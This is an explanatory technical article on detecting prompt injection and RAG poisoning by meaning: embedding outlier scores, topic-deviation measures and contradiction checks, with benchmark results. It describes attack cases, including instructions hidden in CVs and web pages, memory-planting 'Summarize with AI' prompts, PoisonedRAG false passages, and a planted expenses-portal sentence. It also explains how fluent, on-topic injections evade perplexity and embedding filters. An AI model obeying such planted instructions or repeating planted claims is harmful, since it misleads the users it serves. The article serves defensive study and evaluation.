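# Detecting injected text by its meaning: embedding outlier scores, topic deviation and contradiction checks

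## What is injected text, and why look for it by its meaning?

A large language model is a program that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. When someone uses an assistant built on such a model, they supply only part of that sequence. The organisation running the assistant supplies standing instructions, and the software around the model adds material relevant to the request, such as a web page, an email, a file, the output of another program or a note saved from an earlier conversation. Injected text is text that an attacker has placed in this added material for the model to read. Host text is the legitimate document, memory store or conversation around the injected text.

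### How a model comes to read a stranger's words

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system searches a store of passages for the few most closely related to a question and gives them to the model to answer from. An attacker can poison the store by inserting text for the system to retrieve later. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, point out that one poisoned document reaches every user whose question retrieves it. The attacker needs no special access, since the store often includes product reviews, support tickets and public web pages.

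In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named these attacks "indirect prompt injection" and demonstrated them on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. They found that instructions on a web page could steer the assistant in the browser's sidebar even when visitors could not see the instructions. Injected instructions can also arrive in emails and shared code. A model that reads and sends email, or one that writes to a memory shared between applications, could pass an injection on to the next person's assistant.

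Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, meant to plant a lasting preference in the memory of a user's AI assistant when the user clicked. If this works, Microsoft explains, the assistant treats the planted instruction or "fact" as something the user wanted. Microsoft counted over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, according to the passage quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines*.

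A model may act on injected text because it has no separate channels for instructions and data, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database engine can keep a command separate from the values it operates on, but a language model predicts the next token from a single stream. In the post's example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it. The model may treat that line as part of its instructions. Developers can train models to give some parts of the input priority over others, but this adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the result as a mismatch of authority, in which text influences what the system does although its source has no right to direct it.

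Planted instructions often fail. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 12,000 injected instructions, plus some 3,300 more through two internet-scanning services. When they fed such pages to 13 models, the models followed the instructions at most 8 per cent of the time. That peak was for smaller models reading plain text, and the rate fell to around 1 per cent or less when the page kept its markup. Purpose-built attacks in benchmarks succeed far more often, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites success rates above 60 per cent across leading models. In the study by Khodayari and colleagues, 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of cases. However, their search began from 3,963 known phrases, so it could not have found an injection written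 in ordinary words.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes whether an injection is present in the input from whether it succeeds in changing what the model does. Detectors that look for injected text, including those that score texts by meaning, check only whether it is present.

### Instructions and false claims

Injected text can carry an instruction for the model to follow or a false claim for it to repeat. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) built the best-known false-claim attack, *PoisonedRAG*. They picked a question and a wrong answer, such as that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, and wrote passages supporting that answer. Adding five passages per question to a store of 2,681,468 legitimate ones made the model give the chosen answer to 97 per cent of the target questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of questions that people typed into a search engine.

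Zou and colleagues also argued that planted instructions serve this purpose less well. A retrieval system is not particularly likely to fetch a bare instruction, and earlier work had shown that detectors catch instructions with few false alarms. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats hijacking a model's behaviour and corrupting a fact as related but distinct problems.

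The distinction matters because a score can respond to one and not the other. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) presents SONAR, a detector that compares each sentence with the user's task and with the other sentences in the retrieved text. One hard case in the paper is a planted request to answer everything in German when the user has asked for a translation. The request contradicts nothing in the task, so its contradiction score is close to zero.

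Suppose a company's staff assistant answers from 1,000 internal help pages, one of which explains which form to fill in for expense claims. Someone adds a fluent sentence to that page saying that a new portal replaces the old form. The claim is false, but the sentence is locally coherent, meaning it fits the sentences around it. In the instruction version, someone instead adds an instruction for the assistant to send anyone who asks about expenses to the portal.

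An employee who asks how to claim a train fare gets the same bad advice whether the injected text is a false claim or an instruction. The false claim contradicts any other help page that still tells staff to use the form, while the instruction contradicts none of them but is unusual because it addresses a machine on a page written for people. Zou and colleagues note that an insider can also plant text in a company's private store, and *ConfusedPilot* (2024) argues that vendors of workplace assistants have concentrated on outside attackers and paid less attention to employees, who can use an assistant with broad permissions to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves.

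### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Most detectors score each text and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the help-page detector produces scores between 0 and 1, and the company sets the threshold at 0.7. An evaluator tests the detector on 1,000 untouched pages and 10 altered ones.

- The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate texts that the detector flags. If 20 of the 1,000 untouched pages score above 0.7, it is 0.02.
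- The miss rate is the share of injected texts that the detector fails to flag. If 4 of the 10 altered pages score below 0.7, it is 0.4, and the detection rate is 0.6.

If the threshold were raised to 0.9, the detector would flag fewer legitimate pages but miss more altered ones. Its operating point is the threshold it uses together with the two error rates that result.

Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random injected text scores higher than a random legitimate one. An AUROC of 0.8 means that the injected text scores higher in 8 of 10 such pairs. A value of 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect ranking, and a value well below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank the texts the wrong way round. Because the AUROC measures only ranking, a detector can have a respectable AUROC and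 still catch nothing at its operating point, as happens in the results below.

### Perplexity, and why it is not enough

The obvious first idea is to look for odd wording. Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) · Σ log *p*ᵢ ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token after seeing the ones before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Fluent, predictable prose scores low and gibberish scores high.

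Perplexity filtering works on attacks that produce gibberish. Some attackers use an optimisation program to choose tokens for their effect on the model, regardless of whether the result reads as language. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) proposed a filter that blocks any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. In *Machine Against the RAG* (2024), documents optimised to stop a RAG system from answering had an average perplexity of 290.64, against 15.93 for clean documents. Both papers also note that an attacker can narrow this gap by optimising for fluency as well.

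An attacker who writes ordinary prose, or has a language model write it, produces no garbled text for a perplexity filter to flag. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested such a filter against several automated attacks on its Gemini 2.0 model. One attack, which produces readable English, succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time even before it was adapted to the filter. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports that perplexity-based detection also fails against planted documents that make a RAG system give fluent but empty answers.

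For false claims, the most informative test comes from *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026), which also audits how earlier studies evaluated their defences. Kumar and Sahaym computed perplexity with GPT-2, a small, older language model, and set the threshold so that only 1 per cent of clean retrieved passages in a calibration sample exceeded it. They then ran the filter on PoisonedRAG passages in four collections. They used the text released by Zou and colleagues for Natural Questions, and generated new poison from the published template for the medical, financial and legal collections.

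| Collection | Miss rate at the deployed threshold | False-positive rate | Miss rate if 5% false positives are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.000 | 0.005 | 0.809 |
| Medical | 0.062 | 0.000 | 0.046 |
| Financial | 1.000 | 0.005 | 1.000 |
| Legal | 0.551 | 0.000 | 0.392 |

The filter missed all of the original attack's Natural Questions passages, even though its AUROC on them was 0.773, well above chance. The poisoned passages tended to be more surprising than clean ones, but not enough to stand out from the most unusual 1 per cent of legitimate text. On medical poison, the same filter had a miss rate of 0.062 and an AUROC of 0.993, so testing it only on that data would have made it look reliable. Kumar and Sahaym attribute the difference to the collections and to how the text was generated, and they acknowledge that their regenerated medical passages are easier to spot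 than the original attackers' text.

Even the medical result depends on the text around the false claim, because perplexity averages over all the tokens in a text. When Kumar and Sahaym padded the poisoned medical text with sentences from clean documents, the miss rate rose from 0.062 to 0.361. When they shuffled the words of that padding but kept the false claim the same, the miss rate dropped to zero.

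Results also differ on whether poisoned text has higher or lower perplexity than clean text. Mohanty and colleagues report, from the original PoisonedRAG results, an AUROC for perplexity of 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS MARCO, another question-answering collection. By those figures, the poisoned text was less surprising than the clean text. Zou and colleagues calculated perplexity differently from Kumar and Sahaym, so the numbers are not comparable. But a signal whose direction depends on how it is measured is a poor basis for a filter, and neither version catches the attack.

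Lists of forbidden phrases do no better against an attacker who writes well, because there are endless ways to reword an instruction, as David C notes. The portal sentence contains no suspicious phrase or strange wording, so only its meaning could give it away in the text.

### Three signals of meaning

A program can compare the meanings of texts by turning each text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together. The model that Kumar and Sahaym used for retrieval turns each text into 384 numbers. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. For example, the two-number embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and a cosine distance of 0.4.

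Detectors draw on three signals:

- An outlier score is a number saying how far a text lies from a reference set of legitimate texts. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), for example, measures cosine distance from the average embedding of the whole collection.
- Topic deviation is how far a span's subject departs from its host text or from the user's task.
- Contradiction density is the share of compared pairs of statements that a model judges to contradict each other, so 3 contradictions among 50 pairs give 0.06.

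Some systems combine contradiction checks with outlier scores. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) describes a detector that looks for contradictions within and between documents, and measures how far each document is from the average of the batch retrieved with it.

All of these are harder to use on retrieved text, because retrieval favors passages close to the question. RAG systems commonly use the same kind of embedding to decide which passages to fetch, and Zou and colleagues make closeness to the target question a condition of their attack. Injected text that strays far from the subject does not reach the model. The portal sentence has to be about expense claims, like the page it appears on, or nobody asking about expenses would see it.

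## How does an embedding outlier score work?

The defender splits the incoming text into pieces, turns each piece into an embedding, and measures how far it lies from a chosen reference set of legitimate text. That distance is the piece's outlier score, and the defender flags pieces whose score exceeds a threshold.

### Splitting and embedding

A RAG system has usually split its documents already, because it stores them as short passages. Kumar and Sahaym, for example, cut legal contracts into 150-word passages. A detector can score those passages whole or split them into single sentences first.

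An encoder, the model that produces embeddings, computes a list of numbers for every token and then combines these lists into one, a step known as pooling. Xiao and Fan (2026), in *TEXT-ADBENCH*, compared three kinds of pooling: a plain average over the tokens, a weighted average, and the list for a marker token at the end of the text. The end marker did best in most cases. On a set of text messages that included spam, one encoder built from Meta's LLaMA-2 model gave an average AUROC of 0.914 with the end marker and 0.789 with the plain average, using the same messages and detectors.

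Encoders also have a maximum input length. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cut texts at 512 tokens for three of its eight encoders. Text after the cut doesn't affect the embedding, so a detector that embeds a long page as a single input may not score the end of it.

### Choosing the reference set

The reference set defines what counts as normal. It could be the whole store, the other sentences on the same page, or everything one assistant has saved to memory. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a narrower set in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*. They assume that the defender already has clean documents related to the particular questions it wants to protect.

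How well the score works can depend heavily on the collection a text is compared with. *Semantic Chameleon* applied the same distance formula to two collections, one of Wikipedia articles and one of questions and answers from a site for security specialists. The planted documents covered topics such as bypassing a login system. The paper reports F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged texts that really are injected and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best F1 was 0.182 on Wikipedia and 0.014 on the security site. Both values are poor and the comparison was exploratory, but a higher F1 on Wikipedia makes sense because text about bypassing a login stands out more in an encyclopedia than on a security site.

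The reference set also has to be clean. If an attacker poisoned the store before the defender measured it, the poisoned text counts as normal. One of the benchmarks below suggests how badly this can harm detection.

### Measuring the distance

Write *x* for the embedding of the piece to be scored, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ for the reference embeddings, and *μ* for their average, which is called the centroid. The simplest score is the cosine distance from the centroid:

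s(*x*) = 1 − cos(*x*, *μ*).

Scoring by distance from the centroid suits reference text that forms one round cluster. A company's help pages probably form several clusters instead, on subjects such as expenses, holidays and laptops. The centroid then lies somewhere between the clusters, where there may be no pages. Every legitimate page is some distance from it, and a text that mixes all the subjects can score as more normal than any legitimate page.

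A nearest-neighbour score avoids this by comparing the piece only with the reference texts most like it. If *x*₍₁₎ to *x*₍ₖ₎ are the *k* reference embeddings closest to *x*, the score is their average distance:

s(*x*) = (1/*k*) · Σ ‖*x* − *x*₍ⱼ₎‖,

where ‖ ‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. Xiao and Fan use a common variant, the distance to the *k*-th neighbour alone, with *k* = 3. (When all embeddings have length 1, the squared straight-line distance is twice the cosine distance, so the two put neighbours in the same order.) Neighbour scores suit text that forms several clusters or one of irregular shape. Their weak spot is the legitimate page with no companions. If the company has a single page about parking permits, that page has no close neighbours and looks like an intruder.

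Both scores treat every direction in the embedding space alike. Real embeddings vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, and the Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

s(*x*) = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much the reference embeddings vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. The formula gives the squared distance, which ranks texts in the same order as the distance itself. Σ⁻¹ divides each squared step away from the centroid by the variance in that direction. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, and that clean text has a standard deviation of 0.2 in the first and 0.02 in the second. Two texts are each 0.1 from the centroid in a straight line, one in the first number and the other in the second. The first text scores (0.1/0.2)² = 0.25, which is unremarkable, while the second scores (0.1/0.02)²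 = 25. The Mahalanobis distance therefore suits a single cluster that spreads further in some directions than in others.

The difficulty lies in estimating Σ. For an encoder that produces 384 numbers, the covariance matrix has 73,920 distinct entries, and with too few documents the estimate is unstable or has no inverse. Xian and colleagues therefore use shrinkage, which mixes the measured matrix *S* with a perfectly round one:

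Σ = (1 − *β*)·*S* + *β*·(average variance)·*I*.

Cross-validation sets *β*, a number between 0 and 1, by trying several values on data held back from the fit. Shrinkage makes the score stable but somewhat less sharp. In the two-number example, *β* = 0.1 leaves the first text's score almost unchanged, at 0.26, but cuts the second's from 25 to 4.2.

Xian and colleagues report near-perfect detection with this score in almost all their tests, mostly on medical question-answering, and they filtered out over 95 per cent of passages made with the *PoisonedRAG* attack. Each of their own poisoned documents copied a user's question word for word and then added the planted material. Clean documents rarely contain the question. With one encoder, the embeddings of clean passages retrieved from a set of medical textbooks were at about 70 degrees to the question's embedding, while the embedding of a document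 that opens with the question stays close to it. The high detection rate may therefore depend heavily on the copied question. Other scores measure a document's closeness to the question directly.

A fourth score keeps only the directions in which clean text hardly varies. If *v*₁ to *v*ₘ are those directions, each of length 1, a simple version is

s(*x*) = Σ (*v*ⱼ · (*x* − *μ*))².

DRS, a published defence, uses this idea. Kumar and Sahaym, who re-implemented it, describe it as measuring a shift along low-variance directions of clean text. It suits text whose embeddings lie close to a flat sheet inside the larger space. Legitimate pages can differ widely along the sheet without raising the score, which depends only on distance from the sheet. The Mahalanobis distance also gives most weight to movement off the sheet, but it still counts movement along it. An older detector based on principal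 component analysis (PCA) is nearly equivalent to DRS. It rebuilds each embedding from the high-variance directions alone and uses the error as the score, and the squared error is the sum above.

The low-variance score needs a lot of clean text. Kumar and Sahaym first fitted DRS on 199 documents, using an encoder that outputs 384 numbers per document. After subtracting the mean, 199 documents can vary in at most 198 directions, so the sample had no variation in at least 186 others. Any new document, clean or poisoned, will vary a little in some of those directions and look like an outlier. On the medical collection, this version flagged 94.5 per cent of clean documents. After they refitted it on more documents than the encoder has dimensions and corrected how they set the threshold, it flagged 3.5 per cent, though the rate remained higher on other collections.

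### Setting the threshold

Suppose the distances of clean help pages from the centroid have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A threshold two standard deviations above the mean is 0.30 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.40. If the distances follow a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of clean pages lie above it, which means about 23 false alarms in a store of 1,000. At three standard deviations, the threshold is 0.45 and the expected number drops to one or two.

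Distances may not follow a bell curve, though. Without that assumption, the mean and standard deviation guarantee only that at most 20 per cent of clean pages lie at or above 0.40. Many detectors therefore set the threshold directly from the clean scores. Xian and colleagues set theirs at the 95th percentile of their clean documents' scores, so about 5 per cent of those documents score above it.

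New clean documents may do worse than that, because those same clean documents also supplied the centroid and the covariance matrix, and a score tends to make the documents it was fitted to look more normal than new ones. DRS as published uses the same documents to find the low-variance directions and to set the threshold. When Kumar and Sahaym refitted it, they used half of the clean documents to find the directions and the other half to set the threshold at the 99th percentile. Even a held-out percentile can be unreliable, because with 200 clean documents the 99th percentile depends on the two or three highest scores.

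A z-score expresses a distance as a number of standard deviations from the mean, so a help page at a distance of 0.40 has a z-score of 2. Docs.rs' *Module anomaly* documents a gate of this kind in mnemo, a software library that gives AI agents a memory. The library already has rules that look for wording typical of planted instructions. The gate is meant to catch paraphrases that avoid this wording, provided that the rewording moves the embedding away from what is usual for that agent. Each agent has its own baseline, and the gate works separately for each tier of source. It is off by default and runs only if someone has trained a baseline for the agent and set a threshold.

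### How one sentence disappears in a long page

The size of the pieces matters because an embedding summarises everything in the piece. Take a page of 20 sentences and suppose that the page's embedding is the plain average of the sentence embeddings, all of length 1. Nineteen sentences point in the same direction *u*. The twentieth, *v*, is the injected one and has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to the rest. Scored alone, it has a cosine distance of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, far above any threshold considered so far. For the page as a whole,

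cos(page, *u*) = (19 + 0.2) / √(19² + 1² + 2 · 19 · 0.2) = 19.2 / 19.225 ≈ 0.9987.

The page's distance from the benign direction is about 0.0013, roughly 600 times smaller than the odd sentence's distance. When clean pages differ from one another by about 0.05, a shift of 0.0013 is too small to detect. For the page to reach a distance of 0.40, 14 of its 20 sentences would have to point in the odd sentence's direction.

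Real encoders process all the words together rather than averaging exactly, so a sentence's contribution depends on what surrounds it. Xian and colleagues appended one text to another and measured which way the embedding moved. If encoders averaged, adding an unrelated text (one whose embedding is perpendicular to the first text's embedding and equal to it in length) would move the embedding at 135 degrees to the original, partly backwards, however small the weight of the addition. For their least similar pairs, with the encoder Contriever, the angle was about 92 degrees, almost exactly sideways. The figure of 0.0013 therefore illustrates the problem but doesn't predict what a given encoder will do. Real encoders still show signs of dilution. Questions from one medical collection were easier to attack than most, and Xian and colleagues conjecture that this is because the questions are long,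 so appending planted material barely changes their overall meaning.

Scoring each sentence separately avoids the dilution but causes more false alarms, because the company's 1,000 pages contain 20,000 sentences that could each cross the threshold. If each clean sentence independently has a 2.3 per cent chance of crossing it, a clean page of 20 sentences has a 37 per cent chance of containing at least one flagged sentence. To bring the rate per page back to 2.3 per cent, the defender needs a threshold that only about one clean sentence in 870 exceeds.

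Sentences also vary more than pages do. An expenses page might include a phone number, a warning about fraud, an example involving a dentist's receipt, and a line such as "Ask your manager first." None of these is close to the average expenses page. Their differences largely cancel out in the page embedding, but each looks anomalous when scored alone. A threshold calibrated on whole pages therefore flags too many legitimate sentences, and raising it lets through more injected ones. Scoring passages of a few sentences is a compromise, with some dilution and some extra noise.

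None of this helps much with the false sentence about a new expenses portal, because its distance may be no greater than that of the sentences on either side.

### What the benchmarks found

The two largest tests of these scores come from research on anomaly detection, the general problem of finding unusual items in a collection. Xiao and Fan turned eight public collections of labelled text into 12 test sets, treating one or more categories in each as normal and others as anomalous. They combined ten general-purpose detectors with 33 kinds of embedding, counting each combination of encoder and pooling method as a separate kind, and fitted the detectors on normal text only.

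Nearest neighbours had the highest average AUROC, at 0.907. One-class support vector machines, which draw a boundary around normal text, averaged 0.897, and PCA averaged 0.859. Neural-network detectors had no advantage over these older methods. On every test set, the best embeddings came from large language models rather than older encoders such as GloVe and BERT, but no single embedding was best on all of them.

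The 0.907 is a favourable figure for two reasons. First, it uses whichever of the 33 embeddings scored best on each test set, and a defender can make that choice only with labelled examples of future attacks. Averaged over all the embeddings, the nearest-neighbour score falls to 0.777, slightly behind an autoencoder (a neural network that compresses and rebuilds each embedding) at 0.789. Second, five of the 12 test sets come from one collection of Wikipedia entries, where the categories are easy to tell apart. Without those five, the 0.907 falls to 0.847.

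Xiao and Fan also gave each of two language models 100 normal texts and asked it directly to score new texts for abnormality from 0 to 1. For each test set, the table compares the better of the two models with the best of four embedding-based detectors built on related models.

| Collection | Normal text | Anomalies | AUROC, prompted model | AUROC, embedding detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | Company earnings and takeovers | Other news | 0.560 | 0.958 |
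| Text messages | Ordinary messages | Spam | 0.865 | 0.928 |
| Enron emails | Two busy accounts | Accounts with one email | 0.578 | 0.841 |
| Research abstracts | Psychology | Other fields | 0.500 | 0.585 |
| IMDB film reviews | Positive | Negative | 0.731 | 0.547 |
| SST2 film reviews | Positive | Negative | 0.821 | 0.556 |

Prompting did better only on the two sets of film reviews. Xiao and Fan argue that a language model already has a concept of positive and negative opinion, while the embeddings of texts with opposite opinions may not be clearly separated. The prompted models were small, with seven and eight billion parameters, and dated from 2023 and 2024. One of them had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on three of the sets, which is what it would get by giving every text the same score. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well a current model would do with the same prompt.

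Cao and colleagues tested eight encoders with eight detectors on six collections of spam, fake news and offensive language, in which about 3 to 5 per cent of texts were anomalies. OpenAI's embeddings did best overall. The detectors with the highest average ranks on those embeddings were nearest neighbours and a related method, INNE, which builds spheres around sampled points. The best combination reached an AUROC of 0.964 on email spam, but only 0.642 on hate speech and 0.559 on a collection of offensive tweets. Their plots suggest a reason for this gap, since a spam email full of misspelled drug names was at the edge of the embeddings, while a one-line insult, fluent and ambiguous without its context, was in the middle.

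Results on false claims were mixed. The best AUROC on fake news about COVID-19 was 0.954, which Cao and colleagues attribute to differences in style between fake and real stories. On LIAR2, a dataset where spotting a falsehood may require outside knowledge, the best AUROC was 0.792, and some combinations did no better than guessing.

Nearest neighbours, which did so well in these rankings, failed on spam text messages in Cao and colleagues' tests. With OpenAI's three embeddings its AUROC was between 0.17 and 0.32, so it usually ranked spam as more normal than ordinary messages. Unlike Xiao and Fan, Cao and colleagues left the anomalies in the reference set, the data that defines what is normal. They observe that spam forms compact clusters, so a spam message's nearest neighbours are probably other, almost identical spam messages. With a clean reference set and its best embedding, the same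 kind of detector had an AUROC of 0.946 on spam texts in Xiao and Fan's tests. Contamination may not be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's embeddings were mediocre on these messages even with clean data. But a poisoned store carries the same risk. If the five passages that *PoisonedRAG* inserts for a question are already in the reference set, each has four close neighbours and could be scored as normal.

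Most anomalies in both benchmarks are whole categories of text that differ from the normal category. Nobody wrote the psychology abstracts or the takeover reports with a detector in mind, and even the spammers were not trying to match a particular store of documents. Someone who plants text in a help page, by contrast, chooses its subject and wording to fit. The closest test to this uses film reviews, where a negative review shares its subject and much of its vocabulary with a positive one but makes different claims. The embedding detectors in the table were barely better than guessing on these reviews.

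## How is a change of topic measured?

An outlier score needs a collection of clean text as its reference. A detector can measure topic deviation without one by comparing a span with its neighbours, the whole host text, or the user's task.

### Comparing a span with its neighbours

This comparison comes from text segmentation, the problem of dividing a long text at the points where its subject changes. Hearst (1997), in *TextTiling*, started from the observation that writers change much of their vocabulary when they change subject. The program slides two adjacent blocks of sentences along the text, counts the words in each block and computes a similarity at every gap between sentences:

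sim(*i*) = cos(*L*ᵢ, *R*ᵢ),

where *L*ᵢ and *R*ᵢ are the word counts of the blocks before and after gap *i*. A low value with higher values on both sides marks a change of topic. Later versions kept the sliding blocks and changed how they represented the sentences, as *Recent Trends in Linear Text Segmentation* (2024) recounts. Solbiati, Poddar and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Topic Segmentation of Meetings with BERT Embeddings*, replaced the word counts with embeddings.

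To score a single span, a detector can compare its embedding *x*ᵢ with the average embeddings of the few sentences on each side, again written *L*ᵢ and *R*ᵢ:

s_near(*i*) = 1 − ½ · [cos(*x*ᵢ, *L*ᵢ) + cos(*x*ᵢ, *R*ᵢ)].

A sentence inserted into an unrelated passage scores high because it resembles neither the text before it nor the text after it. The first sentence of a legitimate new topic gets a moderate score because it resembles the text that follows.

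Programs of this kind are not very good at finding topic changes, even when nobody is hiding them. On one set of meeting transcripts, Solbiati and colleagues got an error score of 0.391 with word counts and 0.331 with embeddings, on a standard measure where random boundaries score 0.604. The results look worse when individual topic changes are counted. Choi, Jeon and Kang (2026), in *Zero-Shot Cue-Grounded Topic Segmentation of Spoken Documents*, tested several methods on six collections of videos and meetings. For every 100 real topic changes, the word-count version found 61.6 and reported 1,361.8 false ones, so about one report in 23 was correct. An embedding version found only 13.3 of the real changes but made fewer false reports, 71.6.

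Their own method found 55.5 with 58.2 false reports. It uses a language model to look for phrases that announce a new topic, which an attacker has no reason to include, and checks for changes of meaning only when there are no such phrases.

### Comparing a span with the whole host text

Here the reference is the average embedding *μ* of all the spans in the host text:

s_host(*i*) = 1 − cos(*x*ᵢ, *μ*).

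This is the centroid score from the previous section, with a single page as the reference set. It doesn't depend on which sentences are adjacent, so a planted paragraph doesn't pass as normal just because its sentences resemble each other. But the method requires the host text to have one main subject.

### Comparing a span with the user's task

If *q* is the embedding of the user's request, the score is

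s_task(*i*) = 1 − cos(*x*ᵢ, *q*).

Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, combine this comparison with the previous one. Their filter looks for the set of spans that maximises

−½ · log(1 − cos(*q*, *c*)²) − 0.4 · (average squared distance of the spans from *c*),

where *c* is the centroid of the chosen spans, scaled to length 1. The first term is an estimate of mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells about another. For positive similarities it simply rises with the cosine, so it adds no information that the cosine lacks. A cosine of 0.4 gives 0.09 and a cosine of 0.8 gives 0.51. The second term penalises spans that lie far from the rest. The filter gives every span a weight, adjusts the weights over 20 steps, and passes only the highest-weighted spans to the model, 5 for short texts and 40 for long ones.

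Phan and colleagues tested the filter on short passages with a planted instruction to do a different task. In their example, a passage about who designed a building contains an instruction to write a shoe advertisement. The table gives averages over five kinds of attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. RAGDefender is an earlier filter that clusters retrieved passages by their similarity to one another and does not use the question.

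| Filter | What it compares | Correct answers | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 39.43% | 70.49% |
| RAGDefender | Retrieved text with itself | 37.38% | 52.28% |
| Cosine ranking | Span with question | 84.29% | 7.64% |
| MINE | Both | 91.93% | 0.55% |

Comparing the spans with the question removes most of the injected text, and checking whether the spans agree with each other removes most of the rest. RAGDefender did much better in a different setting, where the injected text was one field in a short structured record returned by a software tool. There it cut attack success on the same model from 96.50 to 0.99 per cent, because the injected field differed from the few other fields, which were similar to each other.

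MINE reduced accuracy on clean text only slightly, from 92.51 to 92.22 per cent. But that test used questions about short passages, which suits a filter that keeps only a few spans. For their long texts, Phan and colleagues also kept only cases in which a single span could answer the question. Someone who asks for a summary of a 4,000-word document needs the parts that the filter removes. When the attacker knew the method and matched the injected text to the topic, attack success rose to 4.76 per cent on short texts and 23.20 per cent on long ones.

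A language model can also make this comparison without embeddings. In *PromptSleuth* (2025), a model finds each task in a text, summarises it in two to five words, and judges whether it is related to the user's task. The system reports an injection if any task is unrelated.

### The expenses page again

Suppose an employee asks how to claim a train fare, and an encoder gives four sentences on the expenses page the following distances. The numbers are invented, but real distances should follow the same pattern.

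| Sentence | From neighbours | From whole page | From question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach your receipt to the form. | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Running shoes are half price this week. | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| A new portal replaces the old form. | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Report suspicious phone calls to security. | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the shoe sentence fails all three comparisons. The portal sentence passes all three, and no threshold separates it from the sentence about receipts. The version of the attack that tells the assistant to send people to the portal would probably pass too, because it is also about expense claims. The legitimate warning about phone calls fails the comparison with the question.

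Phan and colleagues don't aim to catch false claims, since a poisoned passage matches the topic of the question by construction.

### Comparing a sentence with what its context predicts

All three scores use embeddings as they come from a general-purpose encoder. A more elaborate approach is to learn what sort of sentence belongs in a given place. Nguyen, Le and McAuley (2025), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning for Text Incoherence Detection*, built IText, which ranks the sentences of a document by how badly they fit. It represents each sentence twice. One embedding comes from the sentence's own words. The other comes from a graph neural network, a model that passes information between linked items, here sentences that are close together in the document. The score is

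(cos(own meaning, context meaning) + 1) / 2,

and a low value marks a misfit. IText learns from unlabelled documents. Its training pulls the two embeddings of the same sentence together and pushes a sentence's embedding away from the context embeddings of sentences in other documents.

To test IText, Nguyen and colleagues took half the documents and replaced one sentence in each with a sentence from a similar document. IText's AUROC was between 0.883 and 0.924 on four collections (abstracts, news, encyclopedia articles and paper introductions). Adding up a sentence's plain cosine similarities to its neighbours scored between 0.707 and 0.890. The amount of context mattered a great deal. On news articles, IText scored 0.914 with a window of six sentences and 0.590 when it linked each sentence only to the sentences just before and after it.

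If an AUROC of 0.914 held within a single news article of 25 sentences, about two legitimate sentences would on average look more out of place than the inserted one, so a reader would still have to pick it out. The differences in score can also be tiny. In the paper's worked example, the inserted sentence correctly has the lowest score in the abstract, at 0.9837, but a legitimate sentence scores 0.985.

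The test also leaves out the hardest cases. Each replacement had to have a cosine similarity between 0.1 and 0.5 to the sentence it replaced, which excluded sentences closer in meaning. When the replacements came from the 10 most similar documents instead of the 100 most similar, IText's AUROC on abstracts fell from 0.883 to 0.841. A sentence written specially for the page can be closer in meaning than one borrowed from another document.

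Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, use probabilities for a similar purpose. Their method locates injected text in a document that is already known to be contaminated. It first cuts sentences into segments wherever the embeddings of two consecutive words have a cosine similarity below zero, which is the neighbour comparison at the scale of words. A trained detector then finds the segments that contain instructions. To find the material that comes with those instructions, the method computes a contextual inconsistency score:

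log P(later text | earlier text) − log P(later text | earlier text + suspect segment).

Both conditions also include the user's instruction. Suppose a small language model gives the later text a log probability of −200 without the suspect segment and −205 with it. The score is 5, meaning that the segment makes the later text about 148 times less probable. Jia and colleagues rely on the observation that attackers usually want a different task from the user's. The portal sentence could easily get a negative score, since a remark about a new portal does not make further talk of forms and receipts less likely.

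### Scoring individual words

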